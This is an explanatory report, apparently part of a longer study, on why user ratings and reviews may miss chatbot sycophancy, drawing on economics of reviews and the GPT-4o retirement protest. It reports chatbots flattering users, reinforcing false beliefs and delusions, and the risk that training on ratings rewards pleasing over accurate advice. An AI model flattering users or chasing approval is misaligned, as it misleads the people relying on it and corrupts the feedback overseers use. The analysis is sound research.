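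But the readers in the model are much better informed than real ones. They know how tastes vary and how satisfied buyers have to be before they post, and they reason perfectly about both. The readers in Li and Hitt's study probably didn't manage this even for hardback books. The model also assumes that quality affects how satisfied each buyer is, and that reviews reflect that satisfaction. Flattery can make the first assumption fail, because a badly advised user may feel perfectly satisfied.

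### How a flattering model gets better reviews

Imagine two chatbots with 1,000 users each. The honest one serves 800 well and 200 badly, and all 200 notice. The flattering one serves 600 well and 400 badly, but 300 of those 400 never notice. For instance, a baker might lose customers because of a pricing mistake the chatbot praised, and blame the weather. Suppose 5% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users write reviews.

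| | Honest model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
| Served well | 800 | 600 |
| Served badly and noticed | 200 | 100 |
| Served badly without noticing | 0 | 300 |
| Positive reviews | 40 | 45 |
| Negative reviews | 40 | 20 |
| Share of reviews that are positive | 50% | 69% |

The flattering model harms twice as many people but gets half as many complaints. The 300 people who don't realize it harmed them count as satisfied users, and 15 of them write positive reviews.

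The flattering model gets better reviews than the honest one because more of its users are satisfied. If every user wrote a review, 90% of the flattering model's reviews would be positive, compared with 80% of the honest model's. If 20% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied ones wrote reviews, the flattering model would still lead, by 97% to 94%. Counting silence, as Nosko and Tadelis did, wouldn't reverse the result either, since 4.5% of the flattering model's users leave a positive review and only 4.0% of the honest model's do. A developer could therefore remove reporting bias completely and still choose the worse model.

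The result depends on how many of the 400 badly served users find out. If 200 do, both models receive 40 positive and 40 negative reviews, and no reader could distinguish the models by these counts. If all 400 do, the flattering model's positive share falls to 27%.

A reader as well informed as those in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues could learn something even from the original numbers. She would know that flattering chatbots get 69% positive reviews and honest ones get 50%, so she would treat the higher score as a warning. Nobody knows the corresponding figures for real chatbots.

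The example also favors the honest model by assuming that nobody resents good advice. If 100 of the people it served well were annoyed at being corrected, and reviewed it as often as other dissatisfied users, its share of positive reviews would drop to 37%.

### Who leaves, who stays and who can't report

Over time, some users discover that they got bad advice, but the mix of remaining users also changes. Suppose a flattering chatbot starts with 1,000 users. Half enjoy the praise and would give it five stars, and the other half find it irritating and would give it two, so the average is 3.5. Six months later, 400 of the first group still use it but only 100 of the second. The average among remaining users is now 4.4, although neither the chatbot nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. A developer who asked only current users might conclude that people grow to appreciate flattery.

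Users may well write an angry review when they leave, like the "moaners" Hu and colleagues describe. But they have no later experience to report, and those who drift away out of mild disappointment may say nothing. Attached users stay, so they can be asked more often, and they have a stronger reason to answer.

Some of the people with the most to report may be unable to write a review. Yang and colleagues list several high-profile cases linked to sycophancy that led to lawsuits against OpenAI, including reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. Users who have died can't review the chatbot, and those who still believe what it told them may recommend it. Relatives might want to report the harm, but they couldn't if only account holders can leave reviews. Even an unbiased sample of surviving, current users would miss these cases, so a developer has to look for them elsewhere,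 such as in complaints from families and court filings.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT, and many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. They described GPT-4o as a companion and a source of emotional support, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was severe enough that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced it would retire the model in February.

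The campaigners were defending a model known for its sycophancy, even without the April 2025 update that OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-4o became available in May 2024, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of a large online forum about ChatGPT, found that posts about emotional engagement, such as using it for mental health support or becoming attached to it, began to rise that same month. By August 2025, people could have used GPT-4o for 15 months, so the campaign is much closer to a set of after-the-fact reviews than to a batch of thumbs-ups.

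Many of the campaigners had reasons other than personal attachment to the chatbot. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts and found that about 27% showed signs of personal attachment and about 13% described practical dependence. These groups overlapped, so roughly two-thirds of the posts showed neither. Some users had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. One said that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Others found it more creative than GPT-5, or objected on principle to a company deciding which model they could use.

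A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by topic. About 15% were about users' own experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% were about how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust the company. People also complained about the notice period and the lack of a suitable replacement. Users could make any of these complaints about an entirely honest model.

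A lonely person who finds a patient listener in a chatbot gains something, even if it agrees with her too readily. She can judge better than anyone whether the conversations comforted her, but she can judge less reliably whether the chatbot misled her about a quarrel with her sister, because she may never have heard her sister's side.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats it as grief at losing a companion rather than a rational judgment that the new models were less capable. It also tested whether the new models had less empathy and found that they did not. This counts against one common complaint, but not against those about lost work or short notice. The paper also relays another researcher's more worrying suggestion that tuning a model for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, models that make their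 users more attached will get better public reviews when the developer tries to replace them.

The campaign shows that people can use a sycophantic model for a long time, think about what it has done for them, and still want to keep it. A developer choosing between GPT-4o and GPT-5 based on such public testimony might well have kept GPT-4o. But flattery may not have been the reason for the support. Warmth, creativity and familiarity could each explain much of it, and these studies didn't compare GPT-4o with an equally warm version that flattered people less.

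Posts about the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 don't show what most users wanted, because people who preferred GPT-5 or didn't notice the change had little reason to post. The findings also depend on which posts researchers collect. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined 150 posts from just after the switch and found emotional attachment in 78% of the Japanese ones but only 38% of the English ones. To learn what GPT-4o's users as a whole thought, OpenAI would have had to ask a random sample of them, including people who had left, how particular pieces of advice had turned out.

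## How do earlier ratings and social pressure distort reviews?

Users who do write a review may not report what they privately think. Suppose the bakery owner privately thinks her chatbot deserves three stars. The review page shows an average of 4.8 from thousands of people, and she has grown fond of the chatbot over a hard winter, so she gives it four.

Researchers have measured similar pressures on a news site, a freelancing platform, eBay and Airbnb. Some of these pressures probably affect chatbot reviews too, but others arise only when the reviewer is rating another person.

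### A random first vote

If a comment gets good ratings early and more good ratings later, people may be copying each other (herding), or the comment may just be good. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment that separated these explanations. They worked with a news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they randomly gave new comments an up-vote, a down-vote or neither. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

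On that site, the random up-vote made the next person to see the comment 32% more likely to up-vote it, and raised its final score by 25% on average. A random down-vote didn't have the opposite effect, as users tended to correct it, according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. The effect of the up-vote also varied with the topic and with whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies.

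Part of the increase came from people changing their opinions, and part from more people voting. Users of the site mostly voted up, so extra votes tended to raise a comment's score even if nobody changed their mind. For example, 10 voters who split 8 to 2 give a comment a score of 6, while 20 who split 16 to 4 give it 12. An average star rating would be the same in both cases, so a visible first review would probably change a chatbot's average by less than 25%.

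Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says social influence creates "path dependence", meaning the final rating depends partly on which ratings happened to come first.

### Eight versions of the same music chart

Researchers need to repeat a process several times from the same starting point to measure how much its outcomes can vary. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) with 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

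The researchers randomly assigned some people to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others could also see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these people among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. They measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group.

Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Which songs were popular also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

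In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 people, researchers secretly inverted the songs' displayed popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

These results are about downloads, so they are better evidence of which products people try than of how people rate them after use. A chatbot that happened to be popular in its first week might attract more users, and therefore more reviews, than an equally good rival.

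### Learning from others and copying them

Earlier ratings can distort later ones even when reviewers have good reason to trust them. If nine diners recommend a restaurant, a newcomer can reasonably expect a decent meal, an inference economists call rational learning. If her meal is bad, she might reasonably conclude that the kitchen was having an off night. But if she therefore gives the restaurant four stars instead of two, the average counts the other diners' opinions a second time and loses the information about her meal.

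Both experiments separate social influence from quality. A random vote contains no information about a comment's quality, so the 25% increase was an error in the score, whatever the voters' reasons. Since all eight music worlds offered the same songs to similar people, quality can't explain why the charts differed.

Neither experiment fully separates herding from rational learning in the minds of the participants. Voters didn't know that the first vote was random, and a download count is a reasonable guide to which of 48 unknown songs to try. The best evidence that more than learning was involved is the asymmetry on the news site. Somebody who treated votes purely as evidence should be roughly as ready to think less of a comment after a down-vote as to think more of it after an up-vote. (Unless, say, she believed that many down-votes were spiteful.)

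For a developer who wants to pool reviews, the damage is similar either way, because the reviewers' errors are no longer independent. Suppose the first review of a chatbot is one star too high, and everyone else has an accurate opinion of it. If they all report their own opinions, the error in the average after n reviews is 1/n. If each person instead reports the midpoint between her own opinion and the current average, each new review corrects only half as much of the remaining error as it should, and after many reviews the error is about

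1.13 / √n

After 100 reviews, the average is 0.11 stars too high instead of 0.01. Getting the error down to 0.01 would take nearly 13,000 reviews.

Earlier ratings can also affect who writes a review. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, studied eBay sellers with good records. After one of these sellers received a negative rating, buyers became more likely to rate the seller, especially if their own experience had been bad. The visible complaint may have made the seller's record more accurate by prompting ratings from people who would otherwise have stayed silent.

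### Rising scores on a freelancing site

People may also inflate a rating to spare the person they are rating. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers and then rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which the researchers had data.

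Ratings might have risen because the freelancers improved. To test this, Filippas and colleagues trained a model on early reviews to predict star ratings from the written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating in this comparison rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the model predicted a rise to only 4.25. By this estimate, about a third of the increase came from employers being more satisfied and the rest from lower standards. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), attributed at least 35% to 45% of the increase to lower standards, so the exact share is uncertain. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015, which also suggests that standards fell.

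The best evidence comes from employers' private answers. The platform began asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again, and told them it wouldn't show their answers to freelancers or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Hardly anyone praised a freelancer in private and criticised them in public. The platform later replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over about nine months, these scores fell while the public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. If the freelancers had improved, both should have risen.

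Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation with a model in which an employer who is unhappy with the work gives a good rating anyway if

b ≤ c × harm to the freelancer

Here b is what telling the truth is worth to her, and c is the share of the freelancer's loss that she feels herself, through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. Suppose b is £5 and c is a tenth. If a bad rating costs him £30 in future work, she feels £3 of that loss, which is less than £5, so she tells the truth. If it costs him £100, she feels £10 of it and gives him a good rating.

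How much a rating harms a freelancer depends on the ratings others get. Four stars does little harm when most freelancers have four, but it may lose someone work once nearly all of them have five. Employers then become reluctant to give four stars, which makes that rating rarer and more harmful. This process has a limit because employers won't pay much extra for a good rating that almost everyone has. In simulations of the model, ratings rise quickly and then level off, as they did on the platform.

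In March 2015 the platform announced that it would calculate a public score for each freelancer from the private scores. It updated this score only after five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. The formerly private scores immediately began to rise, while the tone of employers' written comments changed little. On average, scores were only 0.13 points higher on the ten-point scale than the comments predicted, but the gap widened each month. Since freelancers couldn't identify their critics, fear of revenge doesn't explain the rise well. Employers seem mainly to have wanted to avoid hurting freelancers' prospects, although freelancers may also have told them how much the new score mattered.

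### Why a score near the top says little

Suppose 90% of users are satisfied with a good chatbot and 70% with a worse one. Satisfied users give five stars and dissatisfied users give two. Now suppose three-quarters of the dissatisfied users are too kind to say so and also give five stars.

| | Honest ratings | Kind ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot's average | 4.70 | 4.93 |
| Worse chatbot's average | 4.10 | 4.78 |
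| Chance that the good chatbot leads after 20 reviews each | 93% | 63% |

Kind ratings shrink the gap between the two chatbots' averages from 0.6 stars to 0.15. After 20 kind reviews each, the chatbots tie a quarter of the time, and the worse one leads about 12% of the time. A developer would need about five times as many kind reviews as honest ones to tell the chatbots apart equally reliably. If the site rounded averages to the nearest half-star, both chatbots would show five stars.

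Airbnb rounded its scores this way when Zervas, Proserpio and Byers collected them for *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb*. In 2015, 94% of properties with at least three reviews had 4.5 or 5 stars, and the average was 4.7. Hotels on the travel site TripAdvisor averaged 3.8, and 26% had 4.5 stars or more.

Most of the difference that looks like severe inflation on Airbnb disappears when we compare similar properties. Holiday rentals on TripAdvisor averaged 4.6, and the roughly 2,200 properties that the researchers matched across the two sites averaged 4.7 on Airbnb and 4.6 on TripAdvisor. We can't tell from the scores alone whether guests prefer such places to hotels or are kinder to a host they have met than to a hotel company, whichever site they use.

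The two sites also ranked the matched properties very differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the agreement in 2015 ranged from 0.05 in San Diego to 0.33 in Los Angeles. Zervas and colleagues suggest that the two sites' users have different tastes. But so many properties had the same score that the rankings also depended heavily on the tie-breaker, the number of reviews.

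### Retaliation on eBay and Airbnb

Some unhappy coin buyers on eBay probably left no rating because they feared a bad one in return. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels looked for retaliation in about 700,000 eBay sales across seven countries.

About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left feedback. If they had decided independently, both would have left it in 49% of sales (0.7 × 0.7), but both did so in 64%. Their ratings also matched more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). Sellers typically returned a negative rating within a day but took three days to respond to a positive one. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited for the seller's rating.

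Problems with a sale can leave both buyer and seller unhappy, which would explain some of the match between their ratings, but not why the ratings matched much more closely when the seller rated second.

Bolton and colleagues worked with eBay on two remedies. One was to hide both ratings until both sides had submitted them. The other, which eBay adopted in 2007, added detailed ratings that only buyers could give. eBay published these only as averages, so sellers couldn't tell which buyer had criticised them. The researchers had been wary of removing reciprocity altogether, because satisfied customers also leave feedback to return a favour, and without that motive complaints might have become over-represented. In their laboratory markets, changing how feedback reached traders made reputations more accurate, increased trust and made trade more efficient.

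In 2008 eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with lower ratings before the change tended to get better ones afterwards, though still worse than other sellers'. Perhaps they behaved better once buyers could criticise them without risking a negative rating in return, but some may just have recovered from a run of bad luck. Etsy and Discogs have since moved to one-sided feedback too, according to Bolton (2023).

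Airbnb tested the other remedy in May and June 2014. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, compared the old system, which published each review immediately, with one that hid reviews until both sides had written theirs or the time to do so had run out. Under the new system, the share of guests' ratings with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share of their reviews with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. One-star ratings, which guests had sometimes used to hit back at critical hosts, fell by 31%, as Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?*

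Hiding the reviews reduced retaliation, but almost all of the high ratings remained, so fear of a bad review can't have been the main reason for them. Fradkin and colleagues also found no sign that the change helped guests avoid poor hosts.

Harsher reviews aren't always more accurate, either. In another experiment, Airbnb offered some guests who hadn't yet written a review a $25 coupon to write one. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* reports that the resulting reviews were more negative than unpaid ones but less closely related to quality, and that matches between guests and hosts got worse. A developer therefore can't judge a new way of collecting reviews by whether it lowers the scores.

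### Do people go easy on chatbots?

Chatbot users don't have to fear retaliation, and they have less reason to feel pity. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation in ratings of products such as films, because a bad rating doesn't obviously hurt anybody, and they note that product scores do tend to be lower and more varied. By that reasoning, chatbot reviews should be more candid than reviews of Uber drivers or Airbnb hosts.

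But chatbots apologise, give encouragement and remember personal details, and some users become attached to them, as the #keep4o campaign showed. Someone who believes that a bad review might get a chatbot she loves retired sooner has a reason to review it generously, much like an employer who likes a struggling freelancer. In the model, her c is above zero. She could become more reluctant to leave a bad review if the developer announced that it would use reviews to decide which models to retire.

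Politeness may also affect clicks. Users of Meta's chatbot tended to leave hearts as a conversation ended, so some hearts may have meant "thank you" or "goodbye", though people may also wait until the end to judge. A developer could test for politeness by having the chatbot ask a random group of users for a rating, and giving the rest a plain form from an independent organisation. If the chatbot got higher ratings when it asked, users would probably be sparing its feelings, or at least treating it as they would a person.

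Users who feel no affection for a chatbot could still be lenient if they are unsure who is to blame for a problem. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels suggest in *Engineering cooperation* that such uncertainty is one reason mildly dissatisfied traders stay quiet. With a chatbot, it is often unclear whose fault a problem was. If the bakery owner's pricing plan fails, she may wonder whether she described her costs badly.

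Users probably rate a chatbot more generously when they feel warmly towards it, and flattery can create that warmth. Their generosity would then add to the advantage that flattery already gives a chatbot in immediate ratings. If users were equally generous to every chatbot, scores would bunch near the top, but a developer could still rank the chatbots. Waiting six months to collect reviews might reduce flattery's advantage as users discover bad advice, but it might also increase that advantage as they become more attached. Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of advice and the user.

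### First impressions of a new model

People start posting opinions of a new AI model within hours of its release, before anyone can know how its advice will turn out. Someone who reviews it six months later may have read dozens of those opinions. If the results from comments and songs carry over, two equally good models could get different reputations because of who happened to post first. A model much better or worse than its rivals would be less affected, as the best and worst songs were.

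Early opinions could also distort a comparison between two versions of a chatbot. Suppose a popular blogger calls the new version cold on the day it is released, and thousands of users then notice coldness they would otherwise have missed. Their reviews would be sincere but would mostly reflect the blogger's opinion.

However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often don't notice flattery, so users of a sycophantic chatbot may need other people's opinions to recognise the problem. When users began complaining publicly about GPT-4o in April 2025, others could reread their own conversations and check whether it had flattered them too. Someone who lowers her rating after finding real examples is giving a better-informed review, while someone who lowers it only because everyone else has is herding. A developer can't distinguish the two from the ratings alone, but a written review that describes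 the examples would help.

### Where a private thumb works better

A user who clicks a private thumbs-up has no earlier score to copy and no audience to impress, so thousands of these clicks should contain more independent information than the same number of reviews written beneath a visible average. The clicks aren't completely independent, since users may have read about the model beforehand. Arena reduces that influence by hiding the models' names until people have voted.

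Thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings therefore work better than reviews when a user can check the answer on the spot, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works or whether the chatbot answered the question she asked. Other people's opinions would add little except pressure to agree. These ratings are also useful in the first days after a release, when reviewers have little experience to report and are especially likely to repeat what they have read.

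Privacy helps less with the bakery plan. If the chatbot has convinced the owner that her sales forecast is sound, she will sincerely click thumbs-up even in private. The private question on the freelancing site worked because employers already knew the work was bad and only needed a safe way to say so.

A developer can collect ratings that are both private and delayed. It could ask the owner for a private rating after six months and show her other people's reviews only after she submits her own. But it couldn't honestly assure her, as the freelancing platform first assured employers, that nothing public would depend on her answers. If the developer plans to use her rating to train the chatbot or decide whether to replace it, she may soften it to protect a chatbot she likes.

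## Can users review advice they cannot check?

The bakery owner can tell within minutes whether the chatbot's spreadsheet formula adds up her costs, and within an evening whether it recommended a good restaurant. But if it tells her that a lump on her neck is harmless, or that she was right to stop speaking to her brother, she may never learn whether the advice was good, however long the developer waits before asking for a review.

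Economists sort goods in much the same way. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can judge by inspecting them, from experience goods, which they have to use first. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use, or only at great expense. One of their examples was having an appendix removed, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased.

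| | When the user can judge quality | In ordinary life | From a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search good | Before relying on it | The colour of a coat | Code that runs or fails |
| Experience good | After using it | The taste of a tinned soup | A restaurant tip |
| Credence good | Perhaps never | A car repair that may have been unnecessary | Medical or moral advice |

A single reply can have qualities of all three kinds. Code for the bakery's website might run right away, slow down during the Christmas rush, and contain a security hole that nobody notices for years.

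A thumbs-up is usually enough for search goods. Waiting before asking for a review should help most with experience goods. With credence goods, the user may learn nothing by waiting, and societies tend to rely on licences, professional standards and the law instead. Dammann's *Electronic Word of Mouth and Consumer Protection* argues that consumer reviews cannot adequately replace such legal protections.

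To find out how well ratings track quality, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the raters. They have found such measures for household products, university teaching and hospital care.

### Amazon stars and laboratory tests

In *Navigating by the stars*, De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016) compared the average Amazon ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products. Of two products, the one with the higher average rating also had the higher test score only 57% of the time, according to CU Boulder (2016), where the researchers worked, compared with 50% expected by chance.

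The 57% is the accuracy of average ratings, so pooling had already removed some of the individual noise. More ratings would have helped with the many averages that rested on too few, but they wouldn't remove a preference for premium brands. The Fiscal Times reported in *Here's Why You Shouldn't Trust Those Product Reviews on Amazon* that the ratings favoured expensive products from these brands by more than the test scores justified. The ratings also failed to predict resale prices, which should be higher for products that last.

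One reason buyers didn't judge these products better, even after using them, may be that everyday products also have credence qualities. A parent soon learns whether a child's car seat is awkward to fit, but learns how well it protects the child only in a crash. Most buyers also own only one car seat at a time, so they can't compare twenty side by side as a laboratory can.

Ratings also depend on who buys the product. Bondi, Rossi and Stevens (2025) explain in *Research: How Top Reviewers Skew Online Ratings* that experienced buyers tend to choose better products, expect more of them and rate them more strictly, so the better product can end up with the lower average. Chatbot ratings would have the same problem if professional writers chose the more candid of two chatbots and marked it down for missing a plot hole, while beginners gave the flattering one five stars.

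The paper on Amazon ratings drew three published replies. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson asked whether objective performance matters to consumers. Russell Winer and Peter Fader argued that the results were neither insightful nor important, and Robert Kozinets pointed out how little of a consumer's experience the paper covered. In *Star wars* (2016), De Langhe and colleagues accept Kozinets's point but maintain that performance matters and that Winer and Fader misunderstood their goals. Köcher and Köcher later replicated the weak match between ratings and test scores in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*

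Simonson's objection has some force for kettles but much less for sycophancy. Someone who gives five stars to a handsome kettle that boils slowly hasn't made a mistake, and a chatbot's users can likewise value a pleasant manner. But whether the bakery's sales forecast is realistic doesn't depend on the owner's taste.

In a field study and four laboratory experiments, Dai, Chan and Mogilner (2018) found that people rely less on reviews when buying experiences than when buying material goods, because they think opinions of experiences depend less on objective quality. The evidence from Amazon suggests that they trust reviews of material goods too much.

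### Popular teachers at the Air Force Academy

Student ratings of teachers are a closer parallel to reviews of advice, because students go to teachers for knowledge they don't yet have. These ratings are also hard to interpret, since good students may pick good teachers and lenient markers may get good ratings.

The US Air Force Academy avoids both problems. It assigns students to professors at random in its core courses, and everyone taking the same course follows one syllabus and sits the same exam. Mathematics professors mark the exams together, each marking the same question for every student. After introductory calculus, students must take further courses that build on it, including several in engineering, even if they plan to specialise in the humanities. Students whom a bad teacher has put off the subject therefore still take the later courses, where the damage can show.

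Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students to rank calculus professors separately by their student ratings, by how well their students did in the introductory course, and by how well the same students did in later courses. Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in the introductory course (a correlation of 0.36) but worse in later ones (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-highest student ratings.

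Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. All the professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have stuck closely to what it tested. Their students did better in the introductory course, while students of senior professors did better afterwards, perhaps because they understood the subject more deeply. When the bakery owner asks for help with her cash flow, a chatbot can likewise give her a finished forecast or make her work out what happens if sales start slowly.

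The effects were small. Having a professor who was one standard deviation better raised a student's marks by about 5% of a standard deviation, in either the introductory course or the later ones. The negative link between ratings and later results held for all six rating questions the paper reports, but it was statistically significant at the 5% level for only three of them. The study also covers only one subject at one unusual institution. Still, any negative link is striking, and random assignment rules out the most obvious alternative explanations for it.

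Students normally rate a course as it ends, so these ratings resemble momentary approval. Asking students again two years later might not improve the ratings much. A student who struggles with aeronautical engineering has had only one introductory calculus teacher, and she can't easily tell whether to blame that teacher, the new course or herself. Carrell and West could see the pattern only by comparing many students taught by different teachers.

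### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

Medical care is the standard example of a credence good, and one study seems to show that patients' approval of it can be misleading. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) followed a representative sample of American adults who had rated their health care and how well their doctors listened, explained things, showed respect and gave them time. Among the 36,428 people whose survival was tracked, the most satisfied quarter had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years than the least satisfied quarter. In the wider sample of 51,946, the most satisfied also spent about 9% more on health care the following year and were more likely to be admitted to hospital.

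One explanation looks a lot like sycophancy. Patients often ask for scans and drugs that will do them little good, doctors often agree, and patients like doctors who agree. The unnecessary treatment can cause harm. Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on satisfaction are more likely to order extras such as advanced scans for new back pain.

Serious illness does not seem to explain the link between satisfaction and death, though very ill people might see their doctors more, grow to appreciate them and die of their illnesses. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health, age, income, smoking and earlier use of care, and found that the satisfied patients reported better health than the others. When they left out people in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, the extra risk of death rose to 44%. They concede that some unmeasured difference could still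 explain the link, and don't recommend ignoring patients' opinions.

In a critical talk, *Can patients be satisfied to death?*, Hays (2015) thinks unmeasured illness is the more likely explanation and the effect is implausibly large. Patients' experiences also change. More than half of those in the most satisfied quarter had moved to a lower one a year later, but the study used a single early rating to predict deaths up to six years afterward.

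The most useful check was a reanalysis of the same data, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (Xu, Buta and colleagues, 2014). It separated deaths that good medical care can prevent from those it can't, such as deaths from late-stage pancreatic cancer. The most satisfied patients had a 26% higher risk of unpreventable death, which was statistically significant, and a 23% higher risk of preventable death, which wasn't. These figures are nearly equal, and the second is much less certain because only about a fifth of the deaths were preventable, so they don't show that satisfaction is linked only to unpreventable deaths. But if bad care explained the link, the link should have been stronger for preventable deaths.

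Of the five questions patients answered, only the one about whether doctors spent enough time with them was significantly linked to mortality by itself. That fits the idea that doctors give more time to seriously ill patients. Elliott, Haviland and colleagues (2013) reported a result that also fits this idea. In their survey of 402,593 older Americans, those who died within a year had reported getting care slightly more quickly than the others. On balance, the original study is weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death.

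A study with nearly random assignment found the opposite. When several ambulance companies serve an area, chance largely determines which one answers a call, and each company has its own preferred hospitals. Two neighbours with the same emergency can therefore end up in different hospitals for reasons unrelated to their health. In *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality*, Doyle, Graves and Gruber used 546,700 emergency admissions of Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) to compare how patients fared at hospitals that earlier patients had rated differently.

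Going to a hospital with a patient rating 10 points higher, on a scale where the average was 67, cut the risk of dying within a year by 2.8 percentage points, from a base of 37.2%, and the risk of returning to hospital within 30 days by 2.1 points, from a base of 15%. After controlling for hospitals' death rates, readmissions and use of recommended treatments, the estimated effect on deaths fell to 2.1 points and was only marginally statistically significant. So the ratings overlapped with these technical measures but may also have contained additional information. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014), a review that Hays co-wrote, also links better patient experience to better clinical outcomes and safety.

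The hospitals' patients answered between 48 hours and six weeks after leaving. Few could have judged whether a surgeon chose the right operation, but they could judge whether the nurses explained things and whether anybody dealt with their pain. Hospitals that do these things well evidently tend to give good medical care too, so the ratings are an indirect sign of medical quality that patients can't judge themselves.

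A chatbot's developer can't count on the same link. Training on ratings would reward kind, clear explanations whether or not the medical content was correct, so a model could earn better ratings without giving more accurate advice. Hospitals may have a milder version of this problem. By the 2014 financial year, patient surveys made up 30% of the score in a Medicare scheme that rewards hospitals for performance. Doyle and colleagues studied patients from 2008 to 2012, when hospitals may have had less reason to chase good ratings.

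### When a later review is worth having

Apart from the hospital ratings, these cases suggest that a later review is good evidence about a piece of advice if the user can see what followed, trace it to the advice, and compare it with what would have happened otherwise. Calculus students see their later marks but can't trace them to one teacher. Amazon customers know which car seat they bought, but they see only some of its qualities and have little to compare it with. This rule is an inference from other services, and nobody has tested it across different kinds of AI advice.

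Users can sometimes accurately review advice that included a false claim about a product. Buyers in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues could see that a feature was missing, knew which chatbot had misled them, and knew they could have chosen not to buy. But if the chatbot had called a car seat the safest on the market, most parents would have remained satisfied whether or not the claim was true.

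A flattering verdict on a manuscript is harder. Suppose a chatbot tells a novelist that her book is ready for literary agents, and 20 agents turn it down. She can see the rejections, but agents reject good books too. To put invented numbers on it, say each agent would take on a good book with a probability of 5% and a weak one with a probability of 1%, and that agents decide independently. Then 20 rejections in a row happen to

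good books: 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time

weak books: 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time

If the chatbot's praise had made her 90% sure that the book was good, she should still be about 80% sure after all 20 rejections. If she had started at 50%, she should be at about 30%. She can reason perfectly about the rejections and still give the chatbot a good review, because its flattery inflated the belief she started with.

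When an AI supports a user's false belief, the user may never realize that the belief is false. A man who thinks his colleagues are conspiring against him, for example, takes their coldness as proof. Some Claude users still approved of conversations that had left them with false beliefs.

### How Reddit users catch ChatGPT flattering them

Some users judge advice before they see its consequences. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with more than 11 million members. They searched for words related to sycophancy, then read discussions to see how people recognised it and what they did next.

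The simplest clue was a reply's wording. Users grew suspicious when it opened by calling an ordinary question beautiful or phenomenal. Others tested ChatGPT deliberately. One start-up founder gave it business ideas that the founder knew were weak, and it supported every one. People also gave the same prompt to rival chatbots, compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or asked a question in several ways to see whether the answer changed with the phrasing. One user suggested asking about the pros and cons of bananas rather than whether bananas might be the reason you feel ill, because ChatGPT will lean towards yes if asked the second question.

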